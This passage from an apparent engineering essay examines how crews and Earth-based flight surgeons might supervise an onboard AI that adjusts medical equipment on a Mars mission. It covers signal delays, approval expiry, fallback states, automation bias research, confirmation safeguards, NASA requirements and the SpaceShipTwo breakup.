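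The last patient has an infected wound that is slowly worsening despite an antibiotic, and the AI proposes a different drug. Harm is 72 hours away. The trend takes 24 hours to become clear, and the new drug takes 12 hours to begin working. The crew could decide in an hour. Doctors on Earth take four hours and again need two round trips.

| Case | Time to effect | Supervisor beside the patient | Elsewhere in the habitat | On Earth |
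|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen supply fails | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Suspected kidney stone | 12 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Slow infection | 72 hours | 37 hours | 37 hours | 40 hours 40 minutes |

Earth can't supervise the oxygen switch because, even with Mars at its closest, a signal's round trip takes just over six minutes, which brings the total to just over ten. The sleeping medical officer has four minutes to spare, but none if she takes eight minutes to wake and respond. If nobody aboard can answer, only automatic action passes the test. The guidance in NASA's *HR-39* allows for this by extending the rule about working without Earth to cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated.

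With the kidney stone, everyone could decide in time, so Earth's expertise can count for more. But a stone that blocks infected urine can become dangerous within hours. If a fever cut the time to effect to three hours, approval from Earth would arrive ten minutes too late. The supervisor therefore needs an estimate of the time to effect before she has the diagnosis that determines it. A cautious rule would use the shortest time among the diagnoses she hasn't excluded. Under that rule, the crew could start an antibiotic while the specialist on Earth studied the scan. *Surgery for interplanetary space missions* (Khanna, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that kidney stones and dental abscesses were the leading surgical causes of evacuation in simulations of a shortened Mars mission.

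For the infection, messages take up only 40 minutes of nearly 41 hours. An alarm that detected the trend six hours earlier would save nine times as much time as eliminating the link delay. People on Earth still could not decide in time during a conjunction, because two weeks of silence is far longer than 72 hours.

Designers can also lengthen the time to effect, as Badger and colleagues recommend for spacecraft. An 80-litre reservoir beside the bed would supply four litres a minute for 20 minutes after the valve stuck. The patient would then have 30 minutes, and the sleeping medical officer's margin would grow from four minutes to 24, though having enough time doesn't make a good decision likely. People on Earth could also decide in time at this distance, but there would be little reason to wait for them.

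### Remote surgery and the cost of delay

The same calculation applies to remote surgery, but on a much shorter timescale. A surgeon at a console moves robotic instruments inside a patient elsewhere while watching on a screen. If a blood vessel tears, the surgeon may have only seconds to respond. *Robot-assisted surgery in space* (Pantalone, Faini and colleagues, 2021) reports that surgeons perform worse once the delay, or latency, exceeds 250 to 300 milliseconds. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026), which came from an international consensus conference, recommends a total latency below 300 milliseconds, and ideally below 200.

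Long-distance operations on Earth can meet this limit. *Clinical and Technical Outcomes of Transcontinental Urological Telesurgery* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 operations on patients in Kuwait, part of a series that ran from December 2024 to November 2025. The surgeon worked from Shanghai, Strasbourg or Muscat, and the team recorded no complications. Tech Newsday's *UK surgeon performs remote robotic surgery on patient 1,500 miles away* (March 2026) reported that a surgeon in London had removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar.

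The best evidence comes from *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 72 patients to remote or local robotic surgery on the prostate or kidney, with operations in China between December 2023 and April 2024. After withdrawals, surgeons completed all 32 remote operations as planned. One of the 31 local cases failed because of a crushed cable before the operation began. Remote surgery met the trial's test of being no more than ten percentage points less reliable than local surgery. However, 32 successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent.

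| Surgeon and patient | Distance | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing and four other Chinese cities (Wang and colleagues) | 1,000 to 2,800 km | 20 to 48 milliseconds |
| Muscat, Strasbourg and Shanghai to Kuwait (Aldousari and colleagues) | 1,590, 5,000 and 7,000 km | 46, 103 and 167 milliseconds |
| London to Gibraltar (Tech Newsday) | About 2,400 km | About 60 milliseconds |
| Operator and robot on the space station (Khanna and colleagues) | Earth to low orbit | 600 to 800 milliseconds |
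| Surgeon and undersea habitat, imitating the Moon (Khanna and colleagues) | Simulated | Up to 3 seconds |

Wang and colleagues measured only the network delay, whereas the recommended limit covers the whole system, including cameras and robot arms. Equipment can add more delay than distance does. In tests of remote eye microsurgery, *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* gives an average total delay of 429 milliseconds, with almost the same result at 3, 20 and 600 kilometres. Surgeons still succeeded at the first attempt in 26 of 27 procedures, so performance does not drop sharply beyond 300 milliseconds in every task.

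The space station received its first surgical robot, a small machine called MIRA, in 2024. According to Khanna and colleagues, it cut rubber bands by itself, and then operators on the ground used it for simple cutting and handling, without a patient. The delay between the operators and the robot was 600 to 800 milliseconds, at least double the recommended maximum, even though the station is only a few hundred kilometres up.

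Undersea tests have imitated conditions on the Moon more closely. Crews lived in Aquarius, a laboratory on the seabed off Florida, for a series of NASA missions called NEEMO. During the ninth mission, in 2006, a remote surgeon used a robot to stitch a simulated patient. With a communication delay like the Moon's, tying a single knot took ten minutes. Displays that predict the instruments' next movements can help, but Pantalone and colleagues put their limit at a delay of about two seconds, which is less than a signal's round trip to the Moon.

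On the twelfth NEEMO mission, by contrast, a surgeon remotely guided an ultrasound probe until it showed a simulated blood vessel, then chose the target, and the robot inserted the needle by itself. The surgeon's decision could tolerate delay, but the needle's movement couldn't. A flight surgeon divides her work in the same way when she sets an oxygen target and leaves a controller to adjust the valve. Robots have since attempted harder tasks. *Surgery in the Next Space Missions* (Pantalone, 2023) describes one that joined pig intestine under the control of AI software in 2022. That was a highly controlled experiment, and Pantalone judged at the time that no surgical robot was capable of full autonomy.

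Surgeons on Earth also plan for losing the link altogether. Fong and colleagues call for spare network capacity and an automatic switch to it, so that the connection works 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. They also want both teams to rehearse a communications failure, and they want a local surgeon available who could do the operation or control bleeding. For high-risk operations, that surgeon should be in the room during the critical stages. Aldousari and colleagues used optical fibre with a 5G network as backup, and an experienced robotic surgeon stood by in Kuwait. Wang and colleagues put a second console in the operating room.

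The standby surgeon also reassures the remote one. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes a remote hysterectomy in Europe with a delay of only 20 milliseconds. The surgeon said they still felt slightly less in control, but that the colleague on site made up for it.

None of the remote operations in the Chinese trial needed a local surgeon to take over, so the trial shows little about how safe a takeover would be. Remote surgery with a local backup would be harder to arrange for a Mars crew. Solar conjunction alone would break the link to Earth for about 2 percent of each 26-month cycle. The backup might be a medical officer with 40 hours of training, and if that officer were the patient, there might be nobody to take over.

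### When the supervisor does not answer

An onboard AI first has to determine whether it has lost contact. If a medical officer doesn't respond, the link might be broken, or the officer might be asleep or still thinking. To check the link, engineers commonly use a "heartbeat", a short message that each side sends at regular intervals. Inside a habitat, a few seconds without one would suggest a fault. A ship ten light-minutes from Earth would notice a failed transmitter on Earth ten minutes late. If the ship's own transmitter failed without triggering an alarm aboard, Earth's heartbeats would keep arriving, and the crew might not learn of the fault until a warning from Earth reached them 20 minutes later.

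The AI should then try another route and another person, such as the medical officer's deputy, and sound an alarm near the patient. Unlike in a sensor failure, the readings may still be good, but the person who approves changes can't be reached. The equipment has to continue somehow in the meantime, and there are four main ways it can do so. The examples below are hypothetical, and in each the obvious choice could kill someone.

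Holding the last setting suits a steady treatment, such as oxygen at four litres a minute, but not a temporary one. Suppose a pump delivers two milligrams of morphine over ten minutes to control severe pain, and then needs approval to drop to one milligram an hour. If the link breaks during those ten minutes and the pump holds its rate, the patient receives 12 milligrams in the first hour instead of just under three, and could stop breathing.

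Returning to a preset would prevent that overdose if someone had chosen a low preset for the pump. But if the patient's illness has progressed, the preset may be out of date. A medical officer might choose a fallback of two litres of oxygen a minute on the first day, and the infection might then raise the patient's need to five. If the patient's saturation changes by three percentage points with each litre, returning to two litres would lower it from 94 to 85 percent.

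An astronaut who loses contact with the habitat behind a ridge can often run her suit herself, because she knows whether she is too hot and doesn't need a link to control it. But if the suit's fan is failing, carbon dioxide builds up in her helmet and impairs her judgement, so she may ignore a prompt to choose a new fan speed. The suit should therefore hand control to her only when she accepts it, and must have a safe setting ready if she doesn't.

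The remaining option is for the system to keep adjusting treatment under a standing authorisation. Treatment can then follow the patient's condition, but only as far as the person who wrote the authorisation foresaw it. Say a flight surgeon permits a pump to give 250 millilitres of fluid whenever a dehydrated patient's blood pressure falls below a set level. On the third day her pressure falls because her heart is failing. The extra fluid backs up into her lungs and her pressure falls again. The pump then gives more, which the authorisation permits even though each dose makes her worse.

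No single default suits all medical hardware. NASA's guidance for SWE-134 allows a system to have several safe states, so a designer could choose one for each stage of a treatment. The morphine pump could finish its first dose and then drop to the lower rate, because the flight surgeon had approved both steps together. The oxygen controller could hold its setting or raise the flow up to a ceiling, but not lower it. The suit could prompt the wearer, then run its fan at full speed if she didn't answer, provided the battery would last until she got back. These combinations are proposals, and nobody has reported testing them on a crew.

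Some outages are predictable. Planners know the date of a solar conjunction years ahead and can calculate when a ship orbiting Mars will pass behind the planet, so a flight surgeon can write instructions for each gap. But an antenna can also fail without warning, so someone has to decide before treatment starts what the system will do if the link is lost, even if contact with Earth is perfect at the time.

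### An approval that arrives too late

Even when every message gets through, an approval can be out of date by the time it arrives, like the command to double the oxygen of a patient whose reading had already recovered. The danger is greater with an opioid. Suppose signals take 20 minutes each way. At noon, a patient with a kidney stone is in severe pain and breathing 16 times a minute, and the AI proposes four milligrams of morphine. The request reaches the flight surgeon at 12:20, she approves it at 12:25, and her approval reaches the ship at 12:45.

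By then the medical officer has lost patience and, at 12:15, injected a dose by hand. The patient's pain has eased, and she is asleep and breathing nine times a minute. The flight surgeon's decision was reasonable given her condition at noon, but it now allows the pump to give her a second dose, which might stop her breathing.

Her approval was 20 minutes old when it arrived, but the readings she had based it on were 45 minutes old. Their age is the sum of two one-way trips, the time she took to decide, and any time a message spent in a queue. If a relay failure had delayed her approval by three hours, the readings would have been 3 hours and 45 minutes old, and no one could have detected the extra delay from a message containing only the word "approved".

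The problem can occur even when the person is nearby. A medical officer in the next module could tap "approve" on a tablet that had lost its connection and go to bed, only for the tablet to send her approval an hour later.

### Checks before the pump starts

When the approval arrives at 12:45, the ship's computer should check whether it has expired. The flight surgeon would set the expiry time by counting from the noon readings, based on how fast the patient's condition could change. For an opioid, she might allow 15 minutes. With a 40-minute round trip, every such approval would expire before it arrived, so she couldn't safely approve individual doses from Earth at this distance. She would have to approve a rule in advance or leave each dose to the crew. Using the ship's clock for both the readings and the expiry would avoid errors from clocks that disagree.

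An approval may also stop suiting the patient's condition before it expires, so the computer should recheck the patient immediately before acting. The flight surgeon might require that the patient is still in pain, is breathing at least 12 times a minute and has had no other opioid for two hours. At 12:45 all three conditions fail, and the pump stays off. SWE-134 requires software to check prerequisites before running a safety-critical command, including whether the system is in the right state. Treating the patient's body as part of "the system" is a proposed extension of that requirement. The check for other opioids also works only if the medical officer has recorded the dose she gave by hand.

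Messages can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the flight surgeon sends approval number 7 and then message number 8, which cancels it. If number 8 takes a faster route and arrives first, the computer has to reject number 7. Sequence numbers make this possible, and they also prevent a second dose when Earth resends a message that the ship has already acted on. NASA requires software to reject commands that arrive out of sequence if carrying them out could cause a hazard. If the cancellation never arrives, numbering can't help, and the patient depends on the approval's expiry time and conditions.

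Numbering the messages from Earth doesn't show what the crew have done, so each approval could also include the setting it is meant to replace. Permission to raise the oxygen from two litres to four would then be void if the medical officer had already moved the valve to three.

Small changes can also add up. If a standing authorisation lets a pump raise its rate by 10 percent an hour while pain persists, each step looks harmless, but after 24 steps the rate is almost ten times the original. Limiting the total increase since a person last reviewed the rate would prevent this. With a limit of 30 percent, the pump could take two steps, but a person would have to review the rate before the third.

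### Writing a standing authorisation

A permission that has to last through a blackout can include the same safeguards. The table gives a hypothetical authorisation for automatic oxygen during a solar conjunction. Its established parts are general rules for spacecraft software or guidance for medical controllers, and they aren't evidence that anyone has authorised an AI to treat a crew this way.

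| Term | Oxygen during a conjunction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Change the flow by up to half a litre at a time, between two and five litres a minute | The FDA recommends limits on amount and rate for closed-loop controllers |
| Conditions | Two oximeters agree, the last increase helped, and there is no smoke alarm | NASA requires prerequisite checks; these medical conditions are a proposal |
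| Order of commands | Reject anything older than the last command carried out | NASA requires this where the wrong order could cause a hazard |
| Cumulative change | No more than one litre a minute above the last flow a person reviewed | Proposal |
| Expiry | 24 hours, renewable by the medical officer | Proposal |
| After expiry | Keep the present flow, make no further changes and sound an alarm | NASA requires software to be able to reach a safe state; this choice of state is a proposal |

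If the flight surgeon's permission expired during a conjunction and the valve closed, this safeguard would harm the patient. Expiry should therefore end the permission to make changes but leave the treatment running. Letting the medical officer renew the permission each day also prompts someone aboard to check on the patient, though a tired officer may renew it without looking.

How broad to make an authorisation is a matter of judgement. One with many conditions will often leave the patient without help in a situation its author didn't foresee, while one with few will let the AI keep acting when it shouldn't, as in the case of the failing heart. The time-budget test offers some guidance. The authorisation has to be broad enough to cover the first response if harm would come before anyone aboard could respond, but it can end sooner and have the AI call the medical officer if she could reach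 the patient in time.

### When contact returns

After a two-week solar conjunction, the flight surgeon's information about the patient is two weeks old, and any commands that built up in a relay may all arrive at once. The ship's computer should continue the current treatment and store those commands without executing them. *Requirements Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* includes a check for a related hazard, that input arriving while software is offline could affect its behaviour when it restarts.

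The AI then reports the present settings, every change it made, the readings and authorisation behind each change, and any requests that expired unanswered. The medical officer adds what she did by hand and what she saw. The flight surgeon compares this with her own records, asks about anything that doesn't match, cancels the old approvals and issues new ones for the current settings. NASA guidance has a similar step for hazardous commands that software has blocked. After the block ends, the operation can resume once the software has verified all the prerequisite checks.

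When Mars is 20 light-minutes away, this exchange with Earth takes at least 40 minutes, and the patient's condition may change again in that time. The new approvals therefore need the same expiry times and conditions as the old ones. The ship's record of which changes took place should normally take precedence over Earth's, but it can also have gaps. If the medical officer forgot to record an injection of morphine, the pump's next limit on the total dose would be too high by the amount injected.

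## Whether overrides and confirmation steps catch errors

An expiry time can stop a ship's computer from acting on an old approval, but not on one that was wrong from the start. Suppose the onboard AI proposes ten milligrams of morphine for a patient who needs two. The medical officer is awake, beside the patient and free to refuse. If she approves the dose, the patient gets an overdose even though the confirmation step worked as its designers intended.

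Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A confirmation step can help only with commission errors, because an AI that misses a problem doesn't propose an action for a person to review.

### A thousand proposed changes

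Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an AI proposes 1,000 changes to a crew's medical hardware during a mission and 20 of them are wrong. The medical officer catches 70 percent of the wrong ones, so she stops 14 and lets 6 through. She also rejects 5 percent of the 980 correct changes, which blocks 49 good changes.

She therefore blocks 3.5 good changes for every bad one. Her review makes the crew safer only if a wrong change does, on average, more than 3.5 times as much harm as blocking a good one. An opioid overdose easily does that much harm, but a needless increase in oxygen may not if the alternative is leaving a patient short of it.

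Now suppose the AI improves and makes half as many mistakes. If the officer stays as careful as before, 3 errors get through. But she finds fewer errors, so she may check less. If she catches only 30 percent, 7 errors get through, one more than before the AI improved.

| Situation | Wrong changes proposed | Caught | Let through | Good changes refused | Good changes refused per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
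| Starting case | 20 | 14 | 6 | 49 | 3.5 |
| Half the errors, same care | 10 | 7 | 3 | 50 | 7 |
| Half the errors, less care (catches 30%, refuses 2% of good changes) | 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| One error in 1,000, little care (catches 20%, refuses 1%) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 50 |

In the last case, the officer would have to review about 5,000 changes to catch one error. That could still be worthwhile if the error would kill someone, but her time might do more good elsewhere.

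The size of the drop in vigilance is invented, but research supports its direction. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when an automatic system was less reliable, though they still did worse than people working manually. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people can't watch effectively for rare faults over many hours, and that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a fault.

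### Physicians who receive wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested whether training protects physicians from automation bias. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the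 AI.

The averages include three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled physicians scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Part of that gap may come from the good advice they didn't get, because both groups had access to AI. The trial can't show how the misled physicians would have done without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were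 79.7 and 19.8 percent. A medical officer with 40 hours of training is probably closer to the inexperienced readers, though an AI that was wrong 30 percent of the time would be unsuitable for a spacecraft.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much smaller effect among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7 percent of the time it led them to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time limits didn't make these reversals more common, but they made the resulting errors larger.

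Medicine is full of numerical decisions like these, and a reviewer can partly correct a wrong number and still do harm. Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with the "weight of advice":

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final decision. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. In the morphine case, suppose the medical officer would have given two milligrams but settles on six after seeing the AI's proposal of ten. Her weight of advice is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.5, so she has overruled the AI but still gives three times the dose she would have chosen alone.

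A weight of 0.5 is realistic. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate, and its influence increased under time pressure. Moving halfway toward an adviser's estimate is often sensible when the adviser is as good as you are, so the habit is hard to condemn in general.

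*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found evidence of automation bias and four did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that much of the effect may come from people who have no reason to check. A medical officer treating a friend has a very good reason to check. However, the physicians in Pakistan were also working within their profession, and wrong advice still misled them, although their patients were fictitious.

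Physicians can fail to use good advice too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians with and without access to a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 percent with access and 74 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A physician who rejects a correct diagnosis makes the same kind of error as the medical officer who refuses 49 good changes.

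### Helping the reviewer

A second trial, in 2026, tried to make physicians more selective about AI recommendations. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings came from three language models of different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

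A ship's computer could provide the same kind of second opinion without contacting Earth. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and if the computer marked a wrong dose as correct, the medical officer could be less careful than if there had been no second check.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. NASA requires software that recommends actions to show its reasons, and a careful reviewer needs them. Yet *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer checking a proposed oxygen increase might therefore find a photograph of the finger clip more useful than a paragraph of reasoning.

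Small amounts of extra effort also affect whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A screen that accepts approval with one tap but requires a typed reason for refusal would push a tired officer toward approval. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and the officer can record her reasons later.

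An AI could also withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm to clinicians' decisions overall but increased false negatives, meaning that clinicians missed more real problems. This may be because people take silence as reassurance. A message such as "I can't tell whether this reading is real" would at least prompt the officer to look at the patient.

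### Supervising a simulated life-support system

The closest evidence to a spacecraft test comes from a computer simulation of a capsule's air supply. Its original version was made for the European Space Agency to study how people perform in a closed cabin, according to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*. The simulated life-support system controls oxygen, pressure and other conditions automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An automatic aid then offers a diagnosis. The operator can verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, with one mouse click each.

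Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21 percent of participants in one earlier study and 75 percent in another followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it hadn't opened the readings they needed to check it. Few people who had checked all the readings made the mistake, so the main problem was failing to check the readings rather than misjudging them.

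Manzey and colleagues then tested 56 engineering students with three versions of the aid. One only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended a repair, and the most automated version carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Students did better and found the work easier with an aid. But automation bias appeared with all three versions, and students who had used the most automated one had trouble when they returned to manual control. Restricting an onboard AI to advice would therefore not remove automation bias, though it might help the crew keep their skills.

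Practice with a faulty system seems to help only with the kind of fault that people have practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later made fewer omission errors but followed wrong diagnoses just as readily. A medical officer would need to practise both with an AI that fails to raise an alarm and with one that gives a wrong diagnosis.

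One experiment casts some doubt on the claim that people on the spot notice what sensors miss. Manzey and colleagues describe how pilots in the experiment received automated advice about ice on their aircraft. When the advice was wrong, they tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Similarly, a medical officer could hold a patient's cold hand and still trust the oximeter's reading.

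Results from students and pilots may not apply to astronauts on a long mission. According to Texas A&M University, its engineers have developed an assistant called Daphne-AT that detects abnormal oxygen or carbon dioxide levels in a spacecraft and suggests what to do. The notes to a podcast interview with Daniel Selva, one of the researchers, describe big benefits in the laboratory but mixed results with experienced crews (TWiT, 2025). Spaceflight may also make supervision harder. *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency* reports that astronauts keep their basic mental abilities in flight, but in some studies did worse at a tracking task when they also had to search their memory. Astronauts may therefore give less attention to an approval request that arrives during another job than they would on Earth.

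### Alarms, habits and modes

Suppose a patient's monitors sound 50 alarms a day and only one requires action. An officer who gets up for each alarm will make 49 unnecessary trips a day, and within a few days she may start silencing alarms from her bunk. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Prescribing software can cause the same problem when it warns about drug interactions so often that clinicians dismiss the warnings by habit.

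A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that people are making mistakes. If 49 of 50 alarms are false, an officer who dismisses 49 could have dismissed only the false ones, or she could have dismissed the real one and accepted a false one. To find out, an investigator would have to compare each dismissal with what then happened to the patient.

Approval requests can become just as routine. If the AI makes its 1,000 proposals in 30 days, one arrives about every 43 minutes, day and night. A standing authorisation could let it make 900 small changes without asking. If the other 100 contained 12 of the 20 errors, 12 percent of the requests the officer saw would be wrong instead of 2 percent, giving her more reason to check them carefully. The remaining eight errors would go unreviewed, so the limits on those 900 changes would have to be tight enough to make a mistake harmless.

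People also make mistakes because they don't know which mode a system is in. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts after its satellite receiver lost its signal and began estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The crew didn't notice the change, and the autopilot steered by the estimates for more than a day. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the accident, argues that automation creates new ways to make errors and delays opportunities to detect them.

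A fallback state can mislead a medical officer in the same way. If an oxygen controller loses its sensor and holds the flow at three litres a minute, the display shows the same number it might show under automatic control. The officer could go to bed believing that the machine will respond if the patient gets worse. Displaying "HOLDING" beside the flow and sounding an alarm when the mode changes would make that mistake less likely.

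### Five safeguards for a command

Designers can require different safeguards before an AI's proposed change takes effect. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a medical officer who is awake and nearby. Nobody appears to have compared all five safeguards in a trial of AI-proposed changes to medical hardware.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
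| Arm, then execute | A knocked button or stray tap | A wrong dose that the officer believes is right | A few seconds |
| Restate the patient and dose | The wrong patient, or a misplaced decimal point | A wrong dose that she copies from the screen | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Second person's approval | One person's slip or misjudgement | A mistake that both people share | A minute or more aboard; at least 6 to 44 minutes from Earth when the crew is at Mars |
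| Veto window | A wrong change that someone notices in time | A wrong change while nobody is watching | The length of the window |
| Physical disconnect | Software that ignores or misreads a command | Harm that has already happened | None beforehand, but someone must then take over treatment |

Restating the dose works best if the officer calculates it before seeing the AI's proposal. If the screen already shows "10 mg", typing "10" shows only that she read it. If she enters 2 mg first and the AI proposes 10 mg, the computer can alert her to the fivefold difference. She might still move toward the AI's figure, but she would know that the two figures disagreed.

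A second reviewer helps more when they judge each change independently. Suppose another crew member also catches 70 percent of wrong changes, and either person can refuse a change. Of the 6 errors that got past the medical officer, fewer than 2 would take effect, but good changes refused would rise from 49 to about 96. If the second person assumes that the officer has checked everything, and catches only a tenth of what she missed, more than 5 errors still get through. The second reviewer should therefore answer before seeing the first one's decision.

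A veto window depends on someone being there to review changes. If the medical officer is asleep or outside for a third of the proposals, about 7 of the 20 wrong changes take effect without review. She misses 4 of the 13 she sees, so 11 take effect in total. With required approval, only 6 would take effect, but about 327 good changes would wait until she was available.

An experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe gives some support to letting people veto an automated aid's actions. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions, and they did better when the aid failed completely. A deadline may have made them concentrate. However, the veto may not explain the result, because the two groups worked under different time pressure and practice strongly affected performance.

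A physical disconnect, such as a clamp on a drug line or a hand-operated valve, works even if the software has frozen, but it can't remove morphine already in the patient's blood. To treat an overdose, the crew would need a drug that reverses morphine's effects and a way to help the patient breathe, and they would need to know where both are before starting the pump.

### What NASA requires when people make mistakes

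Under Requirement 5.2.4, one inadvertent action must not cause a catastrophe. This is a minimum. Engineers must also analyse the errors people might make, and that analysis may show that the system should tolerate two or more inadvertent actions. Requirement 5.2.5 extends the protection to cases where part of the system has already failed. If the system normally tolerates more than one inadvertent action, Bayt allows it to tolerate fewer after a failure, but never less than one.

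For a pump, 5.2.5 means the safeguard shouldn't depend on a single part. Suppose a tablet asks the medical officer to confirm any dose above five milligrams. If the tablet's software freezes and sends her first tap straight to the pump, one slip could deliver 50 milligrams. A separate dose limit inside the pump would protect the patient even if the tablet failed.

An "inadvertent" action most naturally means one the person didn't intend, such as knocking a button or touching the wrong line on a screen. The officer who approves ten milligrams because she trusts the AI intended to approve it. A manufacturer could satisfy the narrow wording of 5.2.4 with a button cover, which wouldn't prevent her mistake.

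Requirement 5.2.12 covers human error more broadly. It says designers should first prevent the error, then make it less likely and help people detect and correct it, and then limit the damage. A confirmation step is therefore a second choice. It would be better to load the pump with a syringe that holds only five milligrams, because nobody could then approve a dose of 50. But someone would have to change the syringe more often, possibly at night, and each change is another chance to pick up the wrong drug.

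### SpaceShipTwo

On 31 October 2014, the experimental rocket plane SpaceShipTwo broke apart over California about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. The copilot, Michael Alsbury, died and the pilot was seriously injured. Scaled Composites had built the craft with a "feather", a tail assembly that turned upward to slow and steady it during reentry. Locks held the feather down until the crew needed it.

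The flight plan called for the copilot to unlock the feather at Mach 1.4, or 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he unlocked it just after Mach 0.8. The NTSB, the American agency that investigated the accident, explains in *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* that the forces near the speed of sound were too strong for the actuators that moved the feather. The actuators did not need to hold it down at that speed as long as the locks were closed. With the locks open, the feather rose without a command, and the craft broke up.

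The feather had an arm-then-execute design. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Co-Pilot's Error Caused Virgin Galactic Crash, Says NTSB*, the copilot pulled one lever to unlock the feather, and both pilots then had to pull two more to raise it. The designers had treated unlocking as a preparatory step, but unlocking at the wrong speed was enough to destroy the craft, even though nobody pulled the other two levers.

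A two-step procedure protects a patient only if the first step is safe by itself. In weightlessness, for example, a drip can't run by gravity, so a crew might squeeze the bag to push fluid toward a pump. Opening the clamp on the line would be the arming step, and starting the pump would be the execution. If the pump's valve couldn't hold back the pressure in the bag, the drug would flow into the patient as soon as someone opened the clamp, while the screen still showed "ready".

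The NTSB gave the probable cause of the SpaceShipTwo crash as the company's failure to protect against a single human error that could be catastrophic. It also found that time pressure contributed to the copilot's mistake, as did vibration and loads he hadn't recently experienced. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, said engineers wouldn't accept such a weakness in a mechanical part and asked, "So why would a single point human failure be acceptable?" (SpaceNews). The developers had worried mainly about unlocking too late, and no warning guarded against unlocking too early, according to Air & Space Magazine's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error*.

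An inhibit, a device that blocks a command until conditions make it safe, can prevent such errors, but it needs its own test and a deliberate way to bypass it. A latch that stayed closed below Mach 1.4 would have stopped the premature unlocking. It could also have jammed or relied on a faulty speed sensor, leaving the crew to re-enter with the feather down. The copilot was supposed to unlock the feather early in the flight so that the crew would discover a stuck lock in time.

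The same applies to crew commands to medical hardware. A ventilator might block an "off" command while it detects that the patient isn't breathing unaided. The medical officer could override the block with a second, different action, such as turning a key, if the sensor is wrong or she has a hand-squeezed bag ready. The rule that crews should be able to override automation allows some overrides to take more than one action.

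### When the override is the mistake

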